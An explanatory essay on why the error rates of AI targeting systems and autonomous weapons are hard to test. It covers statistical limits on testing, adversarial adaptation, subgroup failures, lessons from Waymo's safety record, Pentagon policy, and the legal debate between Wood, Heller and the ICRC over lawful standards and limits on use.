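Only civilians and other protected people count as trials here, because a system cannot wrongly flag a lawful target. A test on 2,900 soldiers and 100 civilians would therefore provide only 100 trials. In the earlier example of 500 fighters among 10,000 people, a classifier needed a specificity of about 99.95% for a flag to be 99% likely to be right. That specificity allows one wrong flag per 2,000 civilians, so demonstrating it would take about 6,000 trials without a wrong flag.

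Exposing a bad system takes far fewer trials. One that wrongly flags 5% of civilians will make about five mistakes in the first 100 trials. A system that met the one-in-1,000 standard would make that many less than once in ten million tests of that length.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety-critical systems have to meet standards that no test could confirm. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure.

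Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they found them and projecting future reliability from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the required reliability after removing 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last and so takes longer to find. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

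Nobody expects a targeting system to meet a one-in-a-billion standard, and a standard of one in 10,000 requires much less testing. At a tenth of a second per image, a computer could work through 30,000 test cases in 50 minutes. Butler and Finelli calculated that even their one-in-a-billion standard could be met after 1.3 years of testing for a system receiving only one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. They added that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. For a targeting system, this could be nearly all of the work. If an investigator needed a day to establish one person's true status, 30,000 people would take about 120 working years.

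Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about tests. They also showed how little a clean record promises about the future. If we know nothing else about a system and it has run for some time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for as long again. More generally, after n clean trials, the chance that the next m will also be clean is about

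n / (n + m)

So if a system passed a test on 3,000 civilians and then scanned an area with 9,500, its chance of wrongly flagging none of them would be 3,000/12,500, or 24%. Good evidence from another source, such as a similar system's record, could raise that chance.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still think, two decades after first making the argument, that tests, redundancy, good engineering practice and the record of past repairs cannot together justify the confidence required in some systems. The people in charge must then use such a system with limited confidence, leave it unused, or openly accept a less strict requirement. They regard the last choice as a political decision about acceptable risk. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, below which nobody can prove a failure rate.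 They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

### Parnas and the defence nobody could test

In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, joined a Pentagon panel on the computing this defence would need. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

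The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but its programmers could not know what either would look like. The enemy could change them on the day of the attack, and could also damage the sensors and communication links. A realistic test was therefore impossible before a war. Other military software also contains bugs that survive testing, but its users find them and programmers fix them. Parnas recalls programmers who flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A nuclear attack would be over before anyone could find and fix the bugs.

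Parnas also explained why testing is more informative for older kinds of engineering. Small changes in the load on a bridge cause small changes in how far it bends, so a bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also hold 15. Software lacks this continuity, so a program that handles inputs of 10 and 20 correctly may fail at 15. Trained models can also lack it, since changing a few pixels sometimes changes the label they give an image.

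Parnas's argument applies only partly to targeting systems. Militaries use them for months or years, which gives developers time to correct mistakes they learn about. A shield against nuclear missiles would also have had to work almost perfectly the first time it was used, while a targeting system can be useful without meeting that standard. His point that an enemy can change its appearance after the tests are finished applies best. Parnas concluded that nobody could justifiably trust the missile shield, which is a weaker claim than that it would fail.

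### What changes between the test and the war

In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) review 45 papers on autonomous weapons and conclude that nobody can fully assure such a weapon's reliability, because its parts interact unpredictably and it meets unexpected situations. They cite only one paper for this, which models a military drone under external attack. Nobody can fully assure a soldier's reliability either, so it is more useful to ask how much each difference between test and war weakens the test result.

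The rule of three assumes that test cases are random, independent draws from the cases the system will encounter in use. Actors on a desert training ground are not a random sample of the people in a wet farming valley. Similarly, 3,000 frames of video from one village are not 3,000 independent trials, because the frames show the same few people in the same light. The 289 images in TNO's test on Ukrainian footage came from only three videos, so they give little indication of how well the classifier would do on other videos.

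In a war, the opponent also chooses some of the cases the system faces. Suppose a system wrongly flags one in five civilians who carry a pipe on the shoulder, and almost nobody else. If fewer than one civilian in 2,000 carries a pipe, its overall error rate could still be one in 10,000. An armed group that noticed the weakness could pay villagers to carry pipes past the drones, either to make the attacker waste missiles or to film the dead. Even an excellent test result would then be a poor forecast of the error rate in use.

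Updates cause a further problem, because a test result applies to the version tested. Suppose a military confirms each week that 300 of the people its system classified are civilians, and developers retrain the system every two weeks. Each version would then have results for at most 600 civilians, so even a flawless record could not show an error rate below one in 200. Results from the previous version are still some evidence if the model has changed little, but developers can't easily tell how much it has changed without testing it again.

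Developers can easily rerun old test cases on every new version. If they also use the failures to guide the next round of training, they gradually fit the model to those cases. Its scores on them then improve faster than its performance in the field, and testers need new cases to detect the gap.

The military also has to learn about the mistakes. If it discovers only a share d of them, a record with no known mistakes limits the discovered error rate, p × d, to 3/n. The limit on the real error rate is therefore

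p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If the military discovers one mistake in five, 3,000 cases without a known mistake show only that the error rate is below about one in 200. If it never investigates, it discovers no mistakes, and a clean record is no evidence of a low error rate. The assessments from Iraq and Syria, in which officials almost never visited the site, suggest that the share of mistakes discovered can be very small.

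### Good averages and bad subgroups

A system can do well on average but very badly with one group of people. In the imaginary test below, 10,000 civilians walk past a drone's camera, 200 of them carrying long tools.

| Civilians | Number | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without long tools | 9,800 | 10 | 0.1% |
| With long tools | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% |

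The military could truthfully report that the system left 99.7% of civilians unflagged in the test. But at harvest time, when half of the people in the fields carry tools, it would wrongly flag about 5% of farm workers. That is about 50 in every 1,000, whereas commanders relying on the test average would expect three.

Reporting results by group would reveal the problem, but the rule of three then applies to each group. Even if the system had made no mistakes with the 200 people carrying tools, its error rate for that group could still have been as high as 1.5%. To show a rate below one in 1,000 for each of 20 groups, testers would need 60,000 trials without an error. They would also have to identify the right groups. A tester who had never watched a harvest might sort people by age and clothing and overlook whether they carry tools.

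### What simulation and proof add

Simulation can supply very large numbers of trials. A developer can generate villagers carrying any kind of tool, in any season and from any angle, and the simulation's designer knows which of them are fighters. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made much longer tests feasible. They thought the main doubts had shifted to whether the test set-up was sound and whether answers were being correctly marked as right or wrong.

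In a simulated village, the designer decides how fighters and civilians behave. If every simulated lookout stares at the road and raises a phone, a system could pass 30,000 trials and still fail to identify real lookouts, who may be sitting in a tea shop. Simulated failures are more useful than successes because developers can look for the same errors in real footage. For example, if a system flags simulated women with sickles, developers can check whether it also flags real ones.

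Formal proof can establish some facts about a trained model as well as the code around it. For example, researchers can prove that changing the brightness of each pixel in a particular image by up to 1% would not alter the model's label. Such a proof covers more variations than any test could. But it applies only to variations of that one image, and it doesn't show that the label is correct. If the model labeled a hoe as a rifle, the proof would show that it makes the same mistake on every variation. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

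### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best evidence that large, imperfect software can do a dangerous job better than people, and that statistics can show it. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in several American cities without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer injuring pedestrians.

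The software still has faults. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article on these figures, reports that the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how the cars handled construction sites. The cars can contact a remote employee for help in unusual situations.

The company calculates these reductions itself, but from crash reports that it must file with the government and that anyone can download. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research institute, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, than human drivers.

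Both sets of figures show why averages need checking. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo now has data from more miles and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. This suggests that the earlier result was mostly chance, although the two figures count different kinds of crash. The reduction also varies by type of crash, from 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections to 48% for front-to-rear collisions. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars seldom ran into the vehicle in front, so many of the remaining front-to-rear crashes are probably other drivers hitting them from behind.

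By the rule of three, these comparisons are harder for rarer outcomes, because a car must drive more miles without the outcome to show that it does better than people.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The first two rates are Waymo's estimates for the places where it operates. The third is the national rate in a 2016 RAND Corporation analysis. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about that analysis, gives the same 275 million miles. Waymo has driven about that far, but it would need more miles because people have died in crashes involving its cars, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo acknowledges that it does not yet have enough data to judge deaths separately.

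*Driving to Safety*, a RAND analysis by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Ladkin, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, considers these calculations still valid. He is right about the arithmetic, but Waymo has since driven enough miles, mostly carrying passengers after release, to settle the comparison with human drivers for injuries. When it first removed the drivers, it did not yet have that statistical proof and had to rely on simulations, supervised driving and engineering arguments. Doing the same with a weapon would mean putting it into use and learning its error rate from the people it killed.

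Waymo's success also depended on conditions mostly missing in war. The company records every mile. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish how far their cars drive. People usually find out soon after a crash whether anyone was hurt, but they may never learn whether a person killed in a strike was a combatant or a civilian. Police records covering 222 billion miles provided a human error rate to compare with Waymo's, and no such rate exists for soldiers. Few people on the road try to make the cars crash, while an enemy may try to make a targeting system fail.

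Even Waymo has to combine results from many versions of its software because, it says, separating them by version would leave too little data for firm conclusions. It says it also checks each new version separately before release. A military would have the same problem and far fewer cases to work with.

A military could get closer to Waymo's position by running a targeting system alongside ordinary operations without using it to guide attacks, so that its mistakes would kill no one. The system would record whom it flagged, and investigators would establish the true status of a random sample of people, including some it had not flagged. But establishing the status of thousands of people in a war zone would be slow and dangerous, and the enemy would have no reason to adapt to a system that was not yet guiding attacks.

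### What armed forces require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but has its own policy of reviewing weapons. Lawyers reviewing a weapon that recognises its own targets depend on test results to know how it will behave, and they may need to review it again after a major retraining. The article does not specify an acceptable error rate or require states to publish their findings.

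The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued by the Pentagon in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in the published terms of its Pentagon contract. The directive requires realistic tests, including against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures, and more tests after a system is changed. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive approval when the military need is urgent. Because the directive applies to weapons, it largely leaves out software such as Maven that only proposes targets.

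These rules address two of the problems above, an enemy who adapts and a system that changes. But they set no acceptable error rate or minimum number of trials, and testers who play the enemy can use only the tricks they think of.

The Pentagon's guidance on AI also covers software that is not part of a weapon. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020 call for AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. That matches the statistics, since a good test result supports using a system in conditions like those of the test, such as on tanks in a desert. An official at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center told GAO that the military could not rely on low-performing AI in combat, because a failure could lead to an attack on a civilian. In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test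 office, which checks major weapons independently of the services that buy them, issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to shrink from 94 people to about 45. His AI strategy of January 2026 listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, and called for the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That is enough time to run a new model on 30,000 recorded cases if the military already has them, but not to collect and label new ones.

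Military Times, citing Politico, reports that in early 2026 Hegseth also cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had a team of ten people assessing civilian casualties, and he cut it to one. In March his deputy, Steve Feinberg, made Maven an official Pentagon programme and pushed all the services to adopt it by September.

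Fewer assessors will probably discover fewer mistakes, so a record with no known mistakes becomes weaker evidence that the system is reliable. Suppose ten assessors discovered 20% of wrongful identifications and one assessor discovers 2%. After 3,000 cases with no known mistake, the military could have concluded with ten assessors that the error rate was below one in 200, but with one assessor it could conclude only that the rate was below one in 20.

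## How reliable would it have to be, and for which uses?

Even when a military knows a system's error rate, somebody has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and no treaty gives a number. People who argue about machine targeting usually have one of four standards in mind:

- **Near-perfection:** the system almost never attacks a protected person.
- **A competent soldier:** it makes no more mistakes than a trained soldier would in the same situation.
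- **The best available arrangement:** it makes no more mistakes than any feasible combination of people and machines.
- **Foreseeable effects:** a commander can predict well enough what it will attack.

The same system can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose it wrongly attacks one in 1,000 of the civilians it observes, while a soldier alone would wrongly attack three in 1,000 and a soldier reviewing the system's proposals would wrongly attack one in 2,000. The system does better than the soldier alone, but it is imperfect and does worse than the two together. Its effects are also foreseeable if the commander knows these figures and they hold where the system is used.

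### Near-perfection

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood argues that the rule of distinction governs how attackers use a weapon. They may not aim at civilians or use a weapon that they cannot direct at a military target. But they may attack knowing that civilians will die, provided that the target is military, they have done what they feasibly can to reduce the harm, and the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Calling a machine unlawful because it will sometimes kill civilians by mistake therefore holds it to a standard of perfection that the law doesn't apply to rifles or artillery.

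In a 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, the law professor Michael Schmitt distinguished a weapon that is unlawful in itself, because nobody can aim it at a military target, from a lawful weapon that somebody uses unlawfully. Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to fire at a city lawfully, but Iraq could have fired them at troops massed in open desert. By the same reasoning, a machine that couldn't tell soldiers from civilians could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert with no civilians.

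The Red Cross applies a stricter test than Schmitt's. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon is indiscriminate by nature unless soldiers can use it lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A drone bought for street fighting that recognised soldiers only in open desert would probably pass Schmitt's test but fail this one. Neither test requires a weapon to be free of errors.

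### A competent soldier

In his 2023 defence of autonomous weapons, Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imagined soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on that reasoning. He says decades of psychological research instead describe people who are biased, frightened and tired. The mistakes in Kunar and on the Vincennes fit that description. His argument lowers the standard a machine has to meet, but it doesn't show that any machine meets it.

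Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) that a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the place and the user. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out of it. He would therefore compare people using an autonomous weapon with people using a conventional one. If a commander would otherwise shell a trench, the autonomous weapon should be compared with an artillery shell, which cannot recognise surrender.

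This reasoning can also count against autonomous weapons. If reliability depends on the user, a good test result with an expert crew is weak evidence that the weapon will be reliable for an army that buys it and trains its crews for a week. The Patriot's record in 2003 suggests how much crew training can matter.

Matching a soldier's error rate is not enough if the machine makes far more decisions. Suppose both wrongly attack one of every 1,000 civilians they see. On average, a soldier at a checkpoint who sees 200 civilians a day would attack one every five days, while a group of drones that sees 20,000 a day would attack 20 every day.

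It is also unclear what "the same situation" means. Courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle known as the Rendulic rule. Wood infers that the law expects less of a pilot than of an infantryman in noticing that an enemy is wounded. But a drone can often fly closer without risking anyone's life, and attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so the standard for a drone should sometimes be higher than for a pilot, even when the drone's picture is blurred.

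### The best available arrangement

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I gives this standard some legal support, because it requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods to minimise incidental harm to civilians. If a commander has both a person and a machine available, and together they would make fewer mistakes than the machine alone, using only the machine is hard to justify. The same reasoning supports removing the human reviewer from tasks in which a reviewer mostly adds errors.

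The standard depends heavily on which arrangements count as available. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, leaving the commander to choose between an autonomous drone, a less accurate weapon and no attack. A military could also make the better arrangement unavailable by never paying for enough analysts. Applying the standard would also require measuring several arrangements under the same conditions, and no military has published such a comparison for telling combatants from civilians.

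### Foreseeable effects

Defenders and critics both accept some version of this standard. Wood says that a system must at least be predictable to count as reliable. His example is the anti-radiation missile, which usually heads for the strongest radio source in its field of view. If a crew fires one where civilian transmitters are also operating and it hits a civilian transmitter, he blames the crew, because the missile behaved as everyone knew it would. The ICRC says commanders must be satisfied, before they switch a weapon on, that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active.

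The ICRC and Wood disagree about systems that nobody can fully explain. The ICRC compares using one to blind firing. It also thinks that machine-learning swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature if users could predict their behaviour only as probabilities. Wood answers that nobody can fully explain how combat dogs and soldiers behave either, yet they can be highly reliable.

Artillery officers already work with probabilities, since they know roughly how widely their shells will scatter but not where each will land. But gunners have measured how that scatter changes, whereas Maven's early models were much less accurate in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. Probabilities are a sound basis for an attack only if there is good reason to think they hold where the commander will use the weapon.

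Foreseeability is also not sufficient. If a commander knows that a drone will attack every third car in a town, its effects are entirely foreseeable, but using it there is plainly unlawful. We can use this standard to determine whether a commander can make an informed choice, but we still need one of the comparative standards to judge the choice.

### The case against aiming machines at people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, whatever their error rate. It argues that a target profile, the pattern that triggers a strike, is too general to capture a person's legal status, which can change within seconds. Someone who steals rifles from a base loses protection from attack if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell them. A sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous,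 because France and Belgium treat it as surrender, but the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

The ICRC adds that sending out many weapons that can't recognise when people are surrendering or wounded could amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting so that nobody survives. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and terrorists.

ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that the ban cover autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase modelled on the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Like that treaty, the ban would not protect the crew of a tank, because the tank would trigger the weapon. The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, warships and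 tanks.

In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to regulate the rest. The group also objects to reducing people to patterns in sensor data in order to kill them. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot respect human dignity and that nobody may be answerable for the deaths they cause.

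### Disagreements about fact and about principle

Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. Wood says that machines can reliably recognise common signs of surrender, such as raised hands and dropped weapons, and that some platforms already do. He adds that the law protects only those who express surrender clearly, so attackers don't have to guess at intentions. The ICRC says that only humans can reliably judge the context of such gestures. Testing a particular system on footage shot from a drone's height could show which of them is right about that system. Nobody has published such a test, so both have claimed more than the evidence supports. Evidence could also show how far these weapons will spread and whether militaries will respect limits on their use, but it may come too late to be useful.

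Even if everyone accepted the same error rates, they would still disagree about which attacks are lawful. Suppose an area contains 40 enemy tanks and two civilian excavators, and a commander expects an autonomous weapon to destroy 30 tanks and one excavator, killing its driver. Wood thinks the attack could be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough, the weapon is the most discriminate one available, and the risk to civilians is not excessive. The ICRC says switching on such a weapon is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

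Wood and the ICRC differ because Wood counts the driver's death as incidental harm, like the death of someone standing beside a tank, while the ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack, so the excavator is itself a target. The ICRC's reading fits the treaty better because the rule on excessive harm concerns the side effects of attacking a military target. The law can excuse a soldier who honestly and reasonably mistakes an excavator for a tank, but a commander who expects the mistake has a weaker excuse.

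The dignity objection is also one of principle. A machine that never confused a civilian with a combatant would answer the ICRC's worry about recognition, but people who think no machine should choose a person to kill would still oppose it. Wood and Heller can accept every fact about how such a machine works and still deny that those facts make its use wrong.

### How limits reduce mistakes

Both sides agree that restricting a weapon's use makes it safer. A simple estimate shows why. Let f be the chance that the system wrongly attacks a protected object it observes. Let D be the number of such objects per square kilometre, A the area in square kilometres, r the number that enter each hour, and T the length of the mission in hours. If the system observes each object once and has enough ammunition, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

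f × (D × A + r × T)

Limits on target type reduce f, because fewer protected objects look like tanks than like trucks. Limits on place reduce D, A and often r, while limits on time reduce T. The table applies the formula to an imaginary system that searches for military vehicles for two hours.

| Setting | Civilian vehicles at the start | Arriving in two hours | Chance of error for each | Expected wrongful attacks |
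|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert | 2 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 |
| Edge of a town | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Edge of a town, tanks only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.04 |

The same software makes 500 times as many mistakes at the edge of the town as in the desert. Shortening a mission helps most in places that are empty when the mission begins. At the edge of the town, cutting it from two hours to 15 minutes would reduce the expected number of mistakes only from 2 to about 1.1, because half of the vehicles were there from the start.

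A cap on ammunition also limits the damage, because a weapon with one warhead can make only one wrongful attack, however bad its software is.

### Six uses, from easiest to hardest

According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, and people supervise almost all of them in real time. The table starts with uses of that kind.

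| Use | Likely wrongful targets | Most helpful limits |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missiles | Airliners and friendly aircraft | Speed, heading, short range |
| Radars and ships at sea | Civilian radars, merchant ships | Known enemy signatures, distance from shipping lanes |
| Armoured vehicles in empty terrain | Construction and farm vehicles | A recent survey of the area, short missions |
| Vehicles near towns | Buses, vans and lorries | Armoured vehicles only, closed roads, human approval |
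| People on a cleared front line | The wounded, the surrendering, medics, remaining residents | A fixed boundary, very short missions |
| People in a city | Almost anyone | None that is sufficient |

**Incoming missiles** are the easiest case because few protected objects behave like them. A ballistic missile can arrive at more than 1,000 metres a second, while an airliner cruises at about 250, so a minimum target speed excludes every airliner without the system having to recognise one. Many cruise missiles fly about as fast as airliners, so a ship's defences also have to use height and heading, and fire only at short range. Switching the system on only when an attack is likely exposes fewer aircraft to it. The Patriot shootdowns show that mistakes still happen when friendly aircraft are flying in the same area.

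**Radars and ships at sea** often have distinctive signatures. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that looks for the sound and shape of one type of enemy submarine. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. A weapon that attacks only known types of enemy radar would not attack a weather radar, which the Harpy might hit. Time limits matter because ships move. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres an hour, so the commander has to check for ships up to 56 kilometres outside the area before a two-hour mission, but only 28 kilometres before a one-hour mission. On land, the commander also has to exclude places where people live close to a radar.

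**Armoured vehicles in empty terrain** are military, and that is unlikely to change during the mission. The main risk to civilians is that the software will misidentify a bulldozer or tractor as an armoured vehicle. A survey just before the attack can establish that none are in the area, and a short mission leaves little time for one to arrive. These precautions don't protect friendly tanks, particularly when both armies use the same model, as in Ukraine. Excluding areas with friendly troops would help, as long as somebody keeps the map up to date.

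**Vehicles near towns** are much harder because armies also use ordinary ones. The ICRC describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus looks the same on both journeys, so better image recognition would not help. A weapon set to attack soldiers' utility trucks could also attack families fleeing in the same kind of truck. Allowing attacks only on tanks and similar vehicles removes most of these errors, and closing a road to civilians puts fewer of their vehicles at risk.

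Correctly identifying a tank is not enough to justify a strike near a town, because the tank may be parked beside a block of flats. Somebody has to estimate how many people are in the flats and weigh their lives against the military value of destroying the tank. That estimate can be out of date within minutes, which is a strong reason for a person to approve the strike just before it happens.

**A front line cleared of civilians** is one place where Wood thinks a machine could operate without direct human oversight. In a note, he describes an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a small area and a short period, and compares this to shelling the trench. After an evacuation, nearly everyone who remains is a combatant, so the low base rate of combatants that causes so many errors in a town is no longer a problem. However, some residents may have refused to leave, and a wide search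 area would include more of them.

The most likely victims are soldiers who are hors de combat (out of the fight because they are wounded or surrendering), and their share grows as the fight goes on. Suppose there are 100 soldiers in the trench and the system fails to recognise half of those who are hors de combat. If four are out of the fight when the system arrives, two are at risk. If 40 are out of the fight half an hour later, 20 are at risk. A strict time limit therefore helps even if no civilian could arrive. The comparison with shelling is also imperfect, because a gunner aims at the trench, while a drone may select a particular man with his hands up.

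Targeting **people in a city** involves almost every difficulty. In a city of a million people with 500 fighters, a system that wrongly flagged only one civilian in 1,000 would flag about 1,000 civilians. Even if it found 475 of the fighters, two-thirds of the people it flagged would be civilians. Limiting it to armed people would spare many of those civilians, but not police officers or guards. Shorter missions would help little because the civilians are already there. A commander could restrict the search to one building known to hold fighters, but whoever had watched the building would then have done most of the work of telling fighters from civilians.

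### What states have agreed

States have discussed these limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon in these elements resembles the American one, but expressly covers any combination of weapons and other components that operate together.

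The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that such a combination may not be fixed. In a network, one sensor may find the target in one attack and a different sensor may find it in the next. Testers would then have trouble measuring the system's reliability, because its parts could change after the test.

According to the ICRC, the July draft called for the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and for tests in realistic and varied conditions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped references to reliability, predictability, explainability and ethics, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. An earlier draft would have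 limited these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, but the July draft did not include that restriction.

According to the transcript of a September meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said that the final text still requires users to be able to understand a weapon's expected effects in different circumstances. At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and called for negotiations on a binding protocol. China said it supported developing rules within the convention, by consensus.

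The Review Conference ended early on 21 November. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN committee calling for one.

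Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to negotiate in another forum where no single country could block an agreement. Supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined that treaty, and they would probably stay out of a new one too.
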